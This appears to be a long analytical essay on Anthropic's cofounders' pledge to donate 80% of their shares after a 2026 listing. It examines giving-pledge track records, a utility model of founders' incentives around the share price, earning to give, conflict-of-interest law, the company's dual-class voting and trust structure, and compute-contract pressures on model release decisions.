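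The lock-up does less to explain the years before the listing. Tuna and Moskovitz, early investors in Anthropic, moved their entire stake to a nonprofit in 2025, while the company was still private. Their spokesperson told The New York Times that they did this so they would not profit personally. An investor may face fewer restrictions than a founder, and the couple also had a fortune from Facebook to live on. Still, their transfer and the shares in the donor-advised funds show that at least some Anthropic stock could be given away before November 2026.

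According to Sataua, a cofounder stays in Founder LLC, which controls the majority of general stockholder votes, as long as they keep 2% of the Class A shares they held at the offering. A cofounder who gave away 80% of those shares would still have ten times as many as they need to stay.

### How often the very rich keep such promises

The closest comparison is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010. Its signatories, mostly billionaires, promise to give most of their wealth to charity during their lives or in their wills. It has no legal force either. The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning Washington research organisation that campaigns against inequality, assessed its first 15 years in *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025).

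The researchers compared estimates of the signatories' wealth with the gifts found in public records. The clearest test concerned signatories who had died, since they could give no more. Of 22 deceased American signatories, 8 (36%) had given away at least half of their fortune, in life or by bequest.

Most of the living signatories had become richer. Of the 57 American individuals and couples who signed in 2010, 32 were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had grown by 283%. The researchers found that only one living couple from the original group, Laura and John Arnold, had already given enough to fulfil the pledge. About four-fifths of the money the 2010 group had given went to private foundations, so much of it may not have reached a working charity yet.

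Most of the method's weaknesses make the record look worse than it is. Large estates can take years to settle, so a researcher may find no trace of a bequest that the will requires. Public records also miss anonymous gifts and some of the giving that goes through privately owned companies. The Giving Pledge sets no deadline before death, so a living billionaire has not broken it even if their fortune has quadrupled.

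Rising markets also make it harder to judge whether a donor kept her promise. If a woman had $10 billion when she signed in 2010, gave away half at once, and left the rest to her family after it had grown to $20 billion, she gave half of what she had when she signed but only a fifth of the $25 billion total. A researcher has to choose which total to use, and the choice matters a great deal when the stock market booms.

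On the other hand, the institute treats foundations generously, counting a gift to one as giving even if the foundation spends only the legal minimum. If success meant that the money reached people who needed it, there would presumably be fewer than eight successes.

Twenty-two people is also a small sample. If they were drawn at random from all signatories, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 57%. But they weren't a random sample, because people who die within 15 years of signing tend to have signed when they were old, and often had settled plans for their estates. Dario Amodei is in his early forties, so his result on the same test might not be known until the second half of the century.

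The figures show that a very rich person's public promise to give money away is weak evidence that they will do it, which is a reason not to count the 80% as already given. Whether Anthropic's founders are more likely than others to keep their word is a separate question.

Some things suggest the cofounders are likely to keep the pledge. Two of them were discussing how to give before they had much money. Jared Kaplan recalled at an event in April 2025 that he and Dario Amodei, then doctoral students, spent a drive to a fellowship event discussing how to find the charities that do the most good. Amodei, Brown and Clark signed a smaller pledge years before the shares were worth billions. All seven made the 80% pledge together, so anyone who backed out would have to explain it to the other six. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that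 donors who made their money from AI have a sense of "extreme peril" that should make them act faster than earlier generations did.

Soskis was less sure about the record of technology executives in general, few of whom, he said, have "actually managed to empty the safe". A promise made early in life is also no guarantee. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was the 1,888th person to join Giving What We Can. After his conviction for fraud, the organisation decided that he had broken its rules and took his name off its list, which is about the strongest sanction it has. No outside body keeps such a list for the 80% pledge.

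A founder might also abandon the pledge for reasons that have little to do with greed. According to Fore, Peter Thiel urged Musk to leave the Giving Pledge because Gates would give the money to left-wing nonprofits. A donor who comes to dislike the likely recipients can withdraw and feel principled about it. Anthropic's founders could also be strongly tempted to delay. If the share price is rising quickly, waiting another year means a larger gift, and the same will be true the year after. A founder could hold pledged shares for decades this way while sincerely intending to give them all away.

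Outsiders will be able to track some of the founders' giving. Because the two Amodeis are directors and officers of a listed company, they have to report gifts of shares to the Securities and Exchange Commission within two business days. It is less clear whether the other five must do so. Sponsors of donor-advised funds have to publish only their totals, not what each fund pays out, so the public may see shares leave a founder's account and never learn which charities benefited.

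The pledge could face its first real test in May 2027, when an early release from the lock-up would let each founder sell up to 69 million more shares. Each has already sold 3.4 million of the roughly 48 million shares that the pledge leaves them, so a founder who sold all 69 million would be selling about 24 million pledged shares. That would not break the pledge if the money went to charity, but it would be an odd way to keep it, because donors who sell shares first pay tax on the gain, which they would avoid by giving the shares directly.

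## How the pledge changes a founder's gain from a higher share price

If Anthropic's share price falls 10% from $83, Dario Amodei's 237,259,602 shares lose about $1.97 billion in value, about $1.58 billion of it on the shares he has pledged and $0.39 billion on those he intends to keep. The pledge has therefore cut his personal financial stake in the share price by four-fifths. The share price's influence on his judgement may have weakened by much less, because it also depends on how much a dollar matters to someone who expects to keep only a fifth of his fortune, and on how much he minds the charities losing $1.58 billion.

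The split between kept and pledged shares is slightly uncertain. After the listing, Amodei reported that he held 202.8 million shares and restricted stock units directly and another 35.9 million through trusts, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Sells Shares Following Recent Nasdaq IPO*. If "personal equity" leaves out the trusts, he could keep all the trust shares and a fifth of the rest, or 32% of the total. A 10% fall would then cost him about $635 million of his own money, instead of $394 million if he kept 20% of the total. There is no sign that he reads the pledge this way, so the figures below use 20%.

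### What a dollar is worth to a billionaire

An extra $10,000 can change the life of someone with no savings, while a millionaire would barely notice it. Economists describe this with a utility function, which assigns a number to how well off a person is at each level of wealth. The number rises more and more slowly as wealth grows.

Let s be the number of shares a founder owns, P the share price, k the fraction of the shares she keeps, and b everything else she owns. Her wealth W is then

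W = b + k·s·P

Let u′(W) be the value to her of one more dollar when she has W. A 1% change in the share price changes her wealth by 1% of k·s·P, and each of those dollars is worth u′(W) to her. The strength of the pull is therefore

k·s·P·u′(W)

The pledge cuts k from 1 to 0.2, so she keeps a fifth as much money from any rise in the share price. But she also expects to end up with about $4 billion instead of $20 billion, and each extra dollar matters more to someone with less money. The net effect on her personal gain from a higher price depends on how quickly the value she places on an extra dollar falls as her wealth grows.

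A common formula for the value of an extra dollar to someone with wealth W is u′(W) = W^(−γ), where γ (gamma) sets how fast that value falls as wealth rises. If b is zero, the pledge multiplies a founder's gain from a higher share price by 0.2^(1−γ).

| γ | Value of the next dollar when wealth doubles | Pull after the pledge, no other wealth | Pull after the pledge, with $279 million in cash |
|---|---|---|---|
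| 0 | Stays the same | 20% of what it was | 20% |
| 0.5 | Falls by 29% | 45% | 44% |
| 1 | Halves | 100% | 95% |
| 2 | Falls by three-quarters | 500% | 448% |

When γ is 1, losing 10% of $4 billion bothers a founder exactly as much as losing 10% of $20 billion, so the pledge doesn't change how much a higher share price matters to her. When γ is 2, each dollar matters 25 times as much to her once she has a fifth of the wealth. But she has a fifth as many dollars at stake, so a given percentage rise in the share price matters five times as much.

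The last column adds the cash from the offering. Each cofounder received about $279 million after the underwriters' discount and before tax, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic七位创始人IPO套现近20亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on the sale. Cash weakens the incentive to raise the share price because it keeps its value when the shares fall, but $279 million is small compared with $4 billion. The Amodeis have some more cash because both also sold shares in June 2025 and April 2026 through tender offers, in which a buyer offers to purchase shares from existing holders at a set price, according to Sloan's *Anthropic founders' combined wealth jumps to $166 bn after record IPO*, which doesn't give the amounts.

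If a founder also had $100 billion from an earlier company, she would be nearly as rich with the pledge as without it. Each dollar would matter about as much to her as before, so the pledge would cut the pull of a higher share price to 27% of what it was, even with γ at 2. The Anthropic cofounders are in the opposite position, since almost everything they own is Anthropic stock.

Nobody knows the right γ for a person with billions. Estimates for ordinary households are often 1 or more, and at those values the pledge leaves a founder's personal financial incentive to raise the share price about as strong as before, or makes it stronger. But those estimates come from people's decisions about mortgages and pensions, and there is no strong reason to think they hold for fortunes a hundred thousand times larger. The table also assumes that the founder is sure she will keep a pledge she could revoke.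 If she thinks she might not keep it, her k is between 0.2 and 1.

### If more money hardly matters

Even if the pledge makes a founder care five times as much about a 10% loss, she may still care very little. With γ = 2, a 10% loss bothers a founder who keeps $20 billion a hundred-thousandth as much as it bothers a household with $200,000, and it bothers a founder who keeps $4 billion a twenty-thousandth as much. Many people would say the exercise is pointless, because someone with $4 billion can already buy anything she wants and would not risk a disaster to have $4.4 billion.

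This may well be right about what money can buy, but it applies even more strongly to a founder who keeps everything. If another $400 million hardly matters to a founder with $4 billion, then another $2 billion hardly mattered to her when she expected to keep $20 billion, and the pledge can't have removed a temptation she didn't have. So this is a reason for outsiders to worry less about the founders' shares in general, but not a reason to think the pledge has made their decisions safer.

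If a higher share price still appealed to a founder, the reason would have to be something other than personal spending, such as status, the wish to win, or the company's needs.

The pledge has not yet affected the founders' status as billionaires. Sloan reported that after the first day of trading, the Bloomberg Billionaires Index put each cofounder's fortune at about $24 billion, which is roughly the value of the whole stake, without subtracting the pledged 80%. All seven had joined the index's 500 richest people after the May funding round. A founder who enjoys that ranking will keep it until she gives the shares away, and may then enjoy a reputation as one of the largest donors in history, which also depends on the share price.

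A founder who left OpenAI to start a rival may also want to win, and may judge whether she is winning by comparing the two companies' valuations, which doesn't depend on who will eventually own her shares.

Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand before the offering, and expected the company to need still more. A founder who believes the world is safer with Anthropic at the front of the industry has a reason to want it to raise that money on good terms.

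### Counting the money meant for charity

So far the model has treated the pledged shares as lost to the founder, as if she had thrown them away. A founder who promises them to causes she believes in presumably still cares what they are worth. Let a be the value she puts on a dollar given to those causes, compared with a dollar she keeps. The pull then becomes

s·P·u′(W)·[k + (1 − k)·a]

For Amodei's stake, a 10% fall would feel like the following losses of his own money.

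| Value of a dollar given, compared with a dollar kept (a) | A 10% fall feels like a personal loss of |
|---|---|
| 0 | $0.39 billion |
| 0.25 | $0.79 billion |
| 1 | $1.97 billion |
| 2 | $3.54 billion |

If a founder gives away 80% purely because she thinks the money will do more good elsewhere, she must value a dollar given at least as much as a dollar kept (a ≥ 1), or she would keep more. At a = 1 she minds a fall in the price as though all the shares were still hers to spend. She may mind it more, because she measures the loss against the $4 billion she keeps rather than the full $20 billion. The pull on her is then 2.2 times as strong as on a founder who cares about no cause and keeps everything if γ is 0.5, and five times as strong if γ is 1. With γ at 0.5, the pledge would leave the pull unchanged if she valued a dollar given at only about 31 cents of her own money.

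These are two different people, however. Someone who cared about the same causes before the cofounders announced the pledge in January 2026 already had a reason to want more money for them, so the announcement would have changed little for her. On this reading, the pledge is mostly evidence that a founder has another use for the money and so is likely to want more of it.

People also give for reasons that don't make them want a larger gift. Amodei justified the pledge by citing the danger that concentrated wealth poses to society. A founder who gives for that reason would be less troubled by a fortune half the size, since there would be less inequality to correct. His a could be close to zero. The same goes for a founder who promised 80% mainly because the other six did. For these founders, the pledge weakens the pull of a higher share price if γ is below 1. So a sincere pledge could strengthen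 or weaken that pull, depending on why the founder made it.

### Earning to give

Some people in the effective altruism movement take well-paid jobs to donate more, which they call earning to give. The jobs are usually in finance or technology, and the best-known advocate was Sam Bankman-Fried, according to Takvim's *Anthropic kurucuları hisselerinin yüzde 80'ini ayırdı* (2026). Earning to give comes with an unusual view of financial risk that matters for a founder who has pledged her shares.

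Brian Tomasik (2013) argued in *When should altruists be financially risk averse* that people wrongly apply their caution about personal finances to charity. Individuals avoid financial risk because money is worth less to them as they get richer, and meeting basic needs matters more than a small chance of a second mansion. But a large charity that can keep expanding, say by vaccinating more children, may use its billionth dollar almost as well as its first. Its donors should then be risk neutral, meaning they should care only about the expected amount they give (the average over possible outcomes, weighted by probability). *Risk aversion*, from Effective Altruism Concepts, lists some surprising implications of risk neutrality, including choosing risky careers and taking unusual financial risks to increase an expected donation.

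In the model, risk neutrality means that every dollar given away has the same value. A founder with $20 billion and nothing to spend it on has little reason to want $30 billion. But if she plans to give the money away and believes that every few thousand dollars saves a life, she has as much reason to want the thirtieth billion as the first.

Risk neutrality also changes which gambles look attractive. Suppose a release has a 60% chance of raising the share price by half and a 40% chance of cutting it by 60%. On average the price rises 6%. A founder who thinks only of her own money, with γ at 1, would turn this down, because to her it is as bad as a certain loss of about 12%. A risk-neutral donor would take it. For Amodei's pledged shares, it would mean an expected gain of about $0.9 billion for charity and a 40% chance of losing $9.5 billion. A founder who reasons as a risk-neutral donor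 therefore loses a reason that ordinary self-interest would give her not to risk the company.

Charities that had counted on Bankman-Fried's money had to do without it after his conviction. Many people have earned to give without committing crimes, but the argument for earning to give has no point at which a donor has earned enough.

### Reasons for a donor to be cautious

Tomasik made an exception to risk neutrality for small, new charities. He argued for risk aversion there because these charities soon run out of good uses for money and because a donor learns more by funding several projects. The essay's headings include "It's hard to spend $1 billion well" and "If you're already rich, focus on spending, not earning". A founder who followed the second would focus on where $16 billion should go rather than on the share price.

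How quickly extra donations become less useful depends on the cause. Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, according to a TechCrunch count that Canelakes cited, and the seven cofounders' pledges come to less than a fifth of that. If the money went to global poverty over many years, all or nearly all of it would probably be useful. Research on AI safety is a much smaller field, and a donor who gave it billions would soon have trouble finding good researchers to pay. Other people's donations add to the problem. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reported an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the valuations of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. If the last billions of a founder's gift do so little good that she values each dollar at a tenth of a dollar of her own, a 10%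 fall in the share price feels like a loss of $0.55 billion, not far above the $0.39 billion that she would lose herself.

The case for risk neutrality is strongest for a small donor. If her investments fail, other people still fund the charity, so her loss hardly affects it. The cofounders are large donors whose wealth depends on the same share price. A 10% fall would take about $11 billion off the seven pledges at once, and would also shrink the gifts that Anthropic's employees plan to make. Effective altruists disagree about how much risk donors should take. The forum post *Against much financial risk tolerance* disputes the usual view, and one reply called it "directionally ambiguous" whether the value of additional money falls faster or slower within a given cause than for an individual.

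Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in *Risk aversion and investment for altruists* that money for preventing catastrophes is most valuable in troubled times. An Anthropic founder's shares will probably be worth most if AI becomes very powerful, when safety research would be most urgent, and that is a reason to want a high price. But if one of Anthropic's own models caused a disaster, the shares would be worth least when the money was most needed.

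Suppose a founder believes that $5,000 given to the best health charities saves one life, which is close to figures that charity evaluators have published. She has found a fault in a new model and thinks that delaying its release would permanently cut the share price by 10%. Her pledged shares would lose $1.58 billion, enough to save about 315,000 lives. She also thinks that releasing the model now carries a one-in-ten chance of an accident that kills a million people, or an average of 100,000 deaths. By this arithmetic, she should release it. Most people would be appalled by that conclusion, including many effective altruists, who generally accept that some things are wrong to do even to raise money for charity.

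The result also depends heavily on the assumptions. If the accident would wipe out 80% of the share price, the release puts the gift at risk too, which adds an average loss of about 252,000 lives. That brings the total to 352,000, so she should delay. The answer changes again if the price would recover from a delay within a month, or if lives become more expensive to save once the cheapest opportunities are gone. She would have to guess all these numbers, and she has a stake in the answer.

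A founder whose cause is AI safety would need to believe that $1.58 billion of extra grants would reduce the risk of catastrophe by more than the release would increase it. That would be very hard to show for a model with a known fault.

Some philosophers also object to judging by averages alone. *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving*, a journal article on the ethics of donation, starts from recent work which holds that a rational and moral person may be risk-avoidant, giving bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would justify. Someone who took this attitude toward the world as a whole would be reluctant to release a dangerous model even if the average outcome looked good. A donor could also be very cautious about disasters without minding much whether her own gift turns out large or small.

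### Giving, selling and owning nothing

The same model can compare the pledge with other things a founder could do with her shares. The table uses Amodei's stake, ignores tax and his other wealth, and shows how strong his personal financial incentive would be for γ at 0.5, 1 and 2.

| What the founder does | Own loss in a 10% fall | Charities' loss | Pull from own money, compared with keeping all the shares |
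|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all the shares | $1.97 billion | None | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Pledges 80% and keeps the promise | $0.39 billion | $1.58 billion | 45% / 100% / 500% |
| Gives 80% now to a fund that holds the shares | $0.39 billion | $1.58 billion | 45% / 100% / 500% |
| Gives 80% now to a fund that sells them | $0.39 billion | None | 45% / 100% / 500% |
| Sells 80%, invests the money elsewhere and gives nothing | $0.39 billion | None | 20% / 20% / 20% |
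| Sells everything, or never had equity | None | None | 0% |

Selling shares does more than giving them away to weaken a founder's financial interest in a higher share price. A founder who sells 80% of her shares and keeps the cash has a fifth as much riding on the price, but she is as rich as before, so each extra dollar matters to her no more than it did. With tax at a combined federal and California rate of about 37%, the 20% in the last column for γ = 2 would rise to about 40%, still far below the 500% for giving the shares away. If she had to decide whether a faulty model was safe to release, her own finances would probably distort her judgement less than if she had given the money away, though few people would admire her more for selling.

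An irrevocable gift has a clear advantage over the pledge because the founder can't change her mind. But the charities are still exposed to the share price until the fund receiving the shares sells them and buys something else. The lock-up rules out most such gifts until late 2027. After that, a founder who didn't want the share price to influence her decisions could ask the fund to sell the shares as soon as it receives them, and sell her own remaining shares too.

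One of Anthropic's directors may soon have a large charitable stake and a small personal one. Financial Express reported that Reed Hastings, the cofounder of Netflix and Anthropic's lead independent director, holds 9,410 shares through restricted stock units, and that a donor-advised fund he set up expressed a non-binding interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the offering. If the fund bought the full amount at $83 a share, a 10% fall would cost Hastings about $78,000 and the fund $30 million. Hastings is rich enough not to notice his own loss, but he might well notice the fund's if he had plans for the money.

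Selling on a fixed schedule makes it harder for a founder to time her sales around a release. Suppose she commits in advance to sell her stake in equal quarterly parts over four years and puts the money into index funds. After two years half of her exposure is gone, and on any one sale date a 10% lower price costs her about $123 million. Under the current lock-up, a founder could sell the first 29% of her holding all at once, and would lose $571 million if the price were 10% lower that week. But outsiders tend to read a founder's sales as a loss of confidence, even when they follow a schedule. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, read the sale in the offering that way, though he accepted that nobody could determine the founders' motives.

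Paying a chief executive no equity would remove her personal financial gain from a higher share price. It would also remove a financial reason to fear an accident, since she would lose only her job if a disaster destroyed the company. She would still be influenced by status, the desire to win and the company's need for capital. Sam Altman already runs OpenAI on roughly these terms, and it would be hard to argue that this has freed the company from commercial pressure.

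The remaining option is to let the founders keep their shares and have people without shares make release decisions. Anthropic's trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, choose most of the board but do not make these decisions. If they did, the share price would not affect the decision-makers' wealth, but the trustees would still depend on the company's staff for nearly everything they knew about a model.

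### How the US government deals with officials' shares

American law has addressed the same conflict for decades. Section 208 of the federal criminal code bars executive branch officials, except the president and vice president, from taking part in a particular government matter that would have a direct and predictable effect on their own financial interests. An official can generally work on a matter involving a listed company if she owns no more than $15,000 of its shares, and she can own any amount of diversified mutual funds. At the offering price, the 20% that Amodei intends to keep is worth more than 260,000 times that $15,000 limit.

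An official with too much stock can hand the matter to someone else, seek a waiver, or sell. Senior appointees often agree to sell within about 90 days of their confirmation. A forced sale could produce a large tax bill, so an official can obtain a certificate of divestiture, which postpones the tax if she moves the money into Treasury securities or diversified funds within 60 days. Henry Paulson used one in 2006, when he left Goldman Sachs to run the Treasury and sold nearly $500 million of the bank's shares. Founders who sell shares to avoid a conflict at their own company can't postpone the tax this way.

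An official who promised to donate her shares later would not satisfy section 208, because she would still own them. Donating them now would satisfy it, unless she was an officer, director or trustee of the charity that received them. The law would then treat the charity's financial interest as hers. If the same rule applied to Anthropic's founders, one who gave her shares to a private foundation and sat on its board would still have a conflict over their full value, although she could never spend any of it on herself. Advising a donor-advised fund would not normally create this conflict.

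In 2020 the government relied on a similar pledge when it hired Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GSK, to help lead its Covid-19 vaccine programme. He kept about $10 million of GSK shares and promised to donate any gain in their value to the National Institutes of Health. He could keep them because he was a contractor and so not covered by section 208, though Senator Elizabeth Warren called on him to sell. He would gain nothing if the shares rose but bear the whole loss if they fell. Under the Anthropic pledge, a founder keeps a fifth of any gain and bears a fifth of any loss.

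## How the founders' votes are separated from their shares

A founder who gives away four-fifths of her shares normally loses four-fifths of her votes. Mark Zuckerberg faced this problem after he and Priscilla Chan promised 99% of their Facebook shares to philanthropy in 2015. He controlled the company through shares with ten votes each, and giving them away would eventually have ended his majority. In 2016 Facebook proposed a new class of non-voting shares that he could donate while keeping his votes. Stockholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan in 2017, shortly before trial.

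Before Anthropic went public, it gave its cofounders most of their votes through a share that has no financial value, so they can keep their pledge to give away most of their shares without losing control. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compared the company's five classes of stock with arrangements at other founder-controlled companies and at the New York Times.

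| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff, investors | General matters, one vote a share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Google and Amazon | Almost nothing | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of directors | No |
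| E | Employees other than the cofounders | A few special matters | No |

### Founder LLC and the Class F share

Anthropic arranged to issue the Class F share to Founder LLC immediately before the offering closed, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus. The share always carries 50.1% of the total votes, and the holders of all Class A shares together cast the other 49.9%. With about 7.4 billion Class A shares, the Class F share casts slightly more than 7.4 billion votes. If Anthropic issued another billion Class A shares, the Class F share would gain about a billion votes too, so new stock cannot dilute the founders' control. Their voting power does not depend on how much of the company they own, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

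Each continuing founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and the majority decides how the LLC votes its 50.1% share. Any four of the seven can therefore direct the whole share, and the two Amodeis need two more founders to win. This spreads power more widely than at Meta, where one man has the majority, though the seven have worked together for years and own almost identical stakes.

The founders also vote their own Class A shares, about 22% of that class, which adds roughly 11 percentage points and brings them to about 61% of general votes. If all seven gave away 80% of their shares and the new owners voted independently, the founders would still have about 52%.

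General stockholder votes cover the election of three of the seven directors, mergers, changes to the charter and proposals from investors, but not the release of a model. A fund that bought every Class A share on the market would still lose all these votes. According to Protos, Anthropic warns buyers in its prospectus that they cannot change the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

Benjamin Mann, an early employee whom many people call a cofounder, has no part in this arrangement. Anthropic said "it's still fair to refer to him as a cofounder" (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). The company reserves Class E shares for employees other than its seven official cofounders, so Mann can presumably hold those instead, which carry no vote on directors or mergers.

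A founder needs to keep only 2% of the Class A shares they held at the listing to stay in Founder LLC and help direct the Class F share, according to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*, a Chinese-language report that draws on Fortune. For Dario Amodei, the minimum is about 4.7 million shares, worth $394 million at the offering price. Press accounts differ on whether the 2% applies to each founder or to all seven together, which matters only if a founder gives up nearly all their shares. A founder who sold every share would lose their vote if the test is individual, but might keep it if the test is collective and the other six held enough. The founders could fulfill their pledge and still meet either test.

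This removes one common reason for founders to put off giving. A founder whose power depends on her shares can tell herself that she must delay the gift because the company needs her in charge. Anthropic's founders can't say this, at least until they are down to their last 2% of shares. If one of them gave away 98%, a 10% fall in the share price would cost her about $39 million instead of nearly $2 billion, and she would have the same say over the company as before.

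Investors usually dislike a gap between voting power and ownership, because people who control a company without owning much of it bear little of the loss from their mistakes. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the interests of the founders and the trust may differ from those of other stockholders.

### Donated shares that the chief executive votes

A proxy is the authority to vote someone else's shares. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic filed two irrevocable proxies with its prospectus, under which charitable stockholders give their votes to Dario Amodei. The proxies cover the 4.6 million shares in donor-advised funds listed beside his own holding in the ownership table.

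These votes hardly matter at present. The shares make up about 0.06% of Class A, and Founder LLC has a majority without them. Such votes could matter much more if the cofounders made their large gifts on the same terms. The seven have pledged about 1.3 billion shares, roughly 18% of Class A. If the recipients gave Amodei irrevocable proxies over all of those shares, he alone would vote about 9% of the general total, including shares that had belonged to the other six. The two existing proxies don't show that future gifts would carry this condition. A fund that wanted to diversify could sell, and a buyer on the open market would presumably get the vote with the share.

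Anthropic's reason for the proxies is understandable. A charity that owned a tenth of the company might vote for whatever raised the value of its holding, and its trustees could argue that they had a duty to do so. Proxies prevent this, but they also stop a charity that cares about AI safety from voting against management.

### The trust's majority

The Long-Term Benefit Trust uses its Class T share to elect and remove four of the seven directors. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a forum post about the company before its listing, the trust is meant to have five trustees, who serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust.

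The trust cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out. To stop a release, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them. Replacing them might take days if the trustees had candidates ready, and much longer if they had to find some.

The trust had the right to appoint four directors, a majority of the board, but it had filled only three of those seats when loops listed the board in early October 2026. Its appointees were Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The other three directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom the holders of preferred shares had elected. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties, so Dario Amodei would have decided the matter if the board had split evenly over a release.

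Before the listing, investors chose the director for Razavi's seat through their preferred shares. Now general stockholders elect all three directors whom the trust does not choose, so in practice four founders can pick them.

Because Anthropic's trust can elect most of the board, Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules on independence. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carried a Reuters report. The trust's power was supposed to make the board more independent of management, but it has also allowed an executive to sit on a committee that independent directors would otherwise run.

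### Who can overrule the trust

Before the listing, the company's charter gave stockholders no way to override the trust. Converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several classes of stock. But the separate trust agreement allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the trust without the trustees' approval. Anthropic did not publish the thresholds at the time, and critics worried that a few big investors such as Amazon and Google could reach them.

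Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust under the new structure. The founders act through the Class F share and the employees through Class E, which votes only on limited matters. An employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so someone who has pledged 500,000 shares would have about five times as many votes as someone who has pledged 100,000. Rijo reported that employees lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor.

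A good argument for this arrangement is that it takes the override away from outside investors, who have the most obvious reason to use it against a cautious trust. The override instead requires agreement between the founders and the employees who have pledged to give away the most, many of whom want to spend the money on reducing risks from AI. An employee who plans to sell everything and keep the money would have very little influence.

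But these employees are not financially disinterested, because the pledged shares that give them votes are worth more to their chosen charities when the share price rises. UA.News' *IPO компанії Anthropic може спрямувати на благодійність до $156 млрд* repeated a TechCrunch estimate that staff had promised shares worth about $23 billion. If the trust installed directors who withdrew a profitable model, and the share price fell by a third, the people with the most power to reverse the decision would be the seven founders, whose own and pledged shares would have lost about $46 billion at the offering price, and the employees whose charities had lost the most. The trustees, who have no shares, would be the only group in the dispute without a financial reason to want the model back, though some founders and employees might think the trustees were right and accept the loss.

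Employees could also protect the trust. The founders apparently cannot overrule it alone, so a chief executive who wanted to remove the trustees would have to convince staff who understand the models and might know about the fault that worried the trustees. This protection depends on how widely the pledged shares are spread among employees. If a few hundred early employees hold most of them, they would also hold most of the Class E votes.

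When most of the founders have left and the Class F share expires, the Class E shares will expire too. Anthropic's board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, which makes it harder for a hostile buyer to replace the directors quickly. The trust would be at its strongest then, because the founders and employees could no longer combine against it. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company then, though he thinks it looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety.

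### How much protection the votes give a safety decision

An investment fund that owned 5% of Anthropic and was angry about a delayed model could not credibly threaten to replace the chief executive, so the founders could keep delaying the model even if the share price fell. At an ordinary listed company, the fund could nominate its own directors, persuade other investors to support them, and use that threat to press for the model's release.

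The Class F share adds less to this protection than press coverage might suggest, because the trust already chooses four of the seven directors. Even if investors controlled all the other votes, they could fill only three seats. The share does prevent investors from using those seats to put pressure on the chief executive, and from approving a sale of the company over the founders' objections. It also gives the founders a part in any attempt to overrule the trust.

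The founders also lose a source of criticism. Outside investors don't always want a company to take more risks. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting stockholders who tried to raise the issue at its annual meetings. Zuckerberg's control let him ignore them, and Anthropic's founders could just as easily ignore investors who worried that the company was being careless.

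Under Delaware law, investors who own at least $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation can still sue to make its directors balance profit against the public purpose. People whom the company's models might harm cannot bring such a suit unless they own enough stock. A court would also be reluctant to second-guess a reasonable decision by disinterested directors to release or delay a model.

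### Pressure that doesn't need a vote

Investors who can't vote the founders out can still sell their shares, and Anthropic needs a lot of money. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company had committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing power by the time it amended its filing in November. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of $17 billion. The comparison exaggerates the danger, because the contracts run for years and the company expects its revenue to keep growing quickly. But if growth stalled, Anthropic would have great difficulty meeting these commitments.

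Many of these commitments are fixed. Anthropic must pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quoted. Spread evenly over seven to ten years, these payments would come to $4 billion to $6 billion every two months. If the company withdrew its best-selling model for two months to repair a safeguard, it would lose that model's revenue and still owe the payments. It has little profit to cover such a loss. In the third quarter, spending $5 billion on short-term computing turned the previous quarter's operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million.

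Compute contracts put less pressure on Anthropic when it delays training, because it can use the chips to serve paying customers instead. The six-week delay that Dario Amodei announced on 30 November may therefore have cost little in the short run. The contracts give Anthropic a much stronger reason to resist withdrawing a product or limiting what customers can do with it.

Some suppliers also finance Anthropic, on terms that depend on its growth. Google can make $30 billion of its funding conditional on revenue targets, and Amazon's funding depends on how much computing capacity arrives. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contracts, so outsiders can't tell how much revenue it could lose before missing one. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of cash rent for chips. The notes carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying, and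 13% if it issues them during what the contract calls a breach period. A year's interest on $42 billion would be about $3.8 billion at 9% and $5.5 billion at 13%. These terms would affect a decision to release a model even if every founder had given away all their shares.

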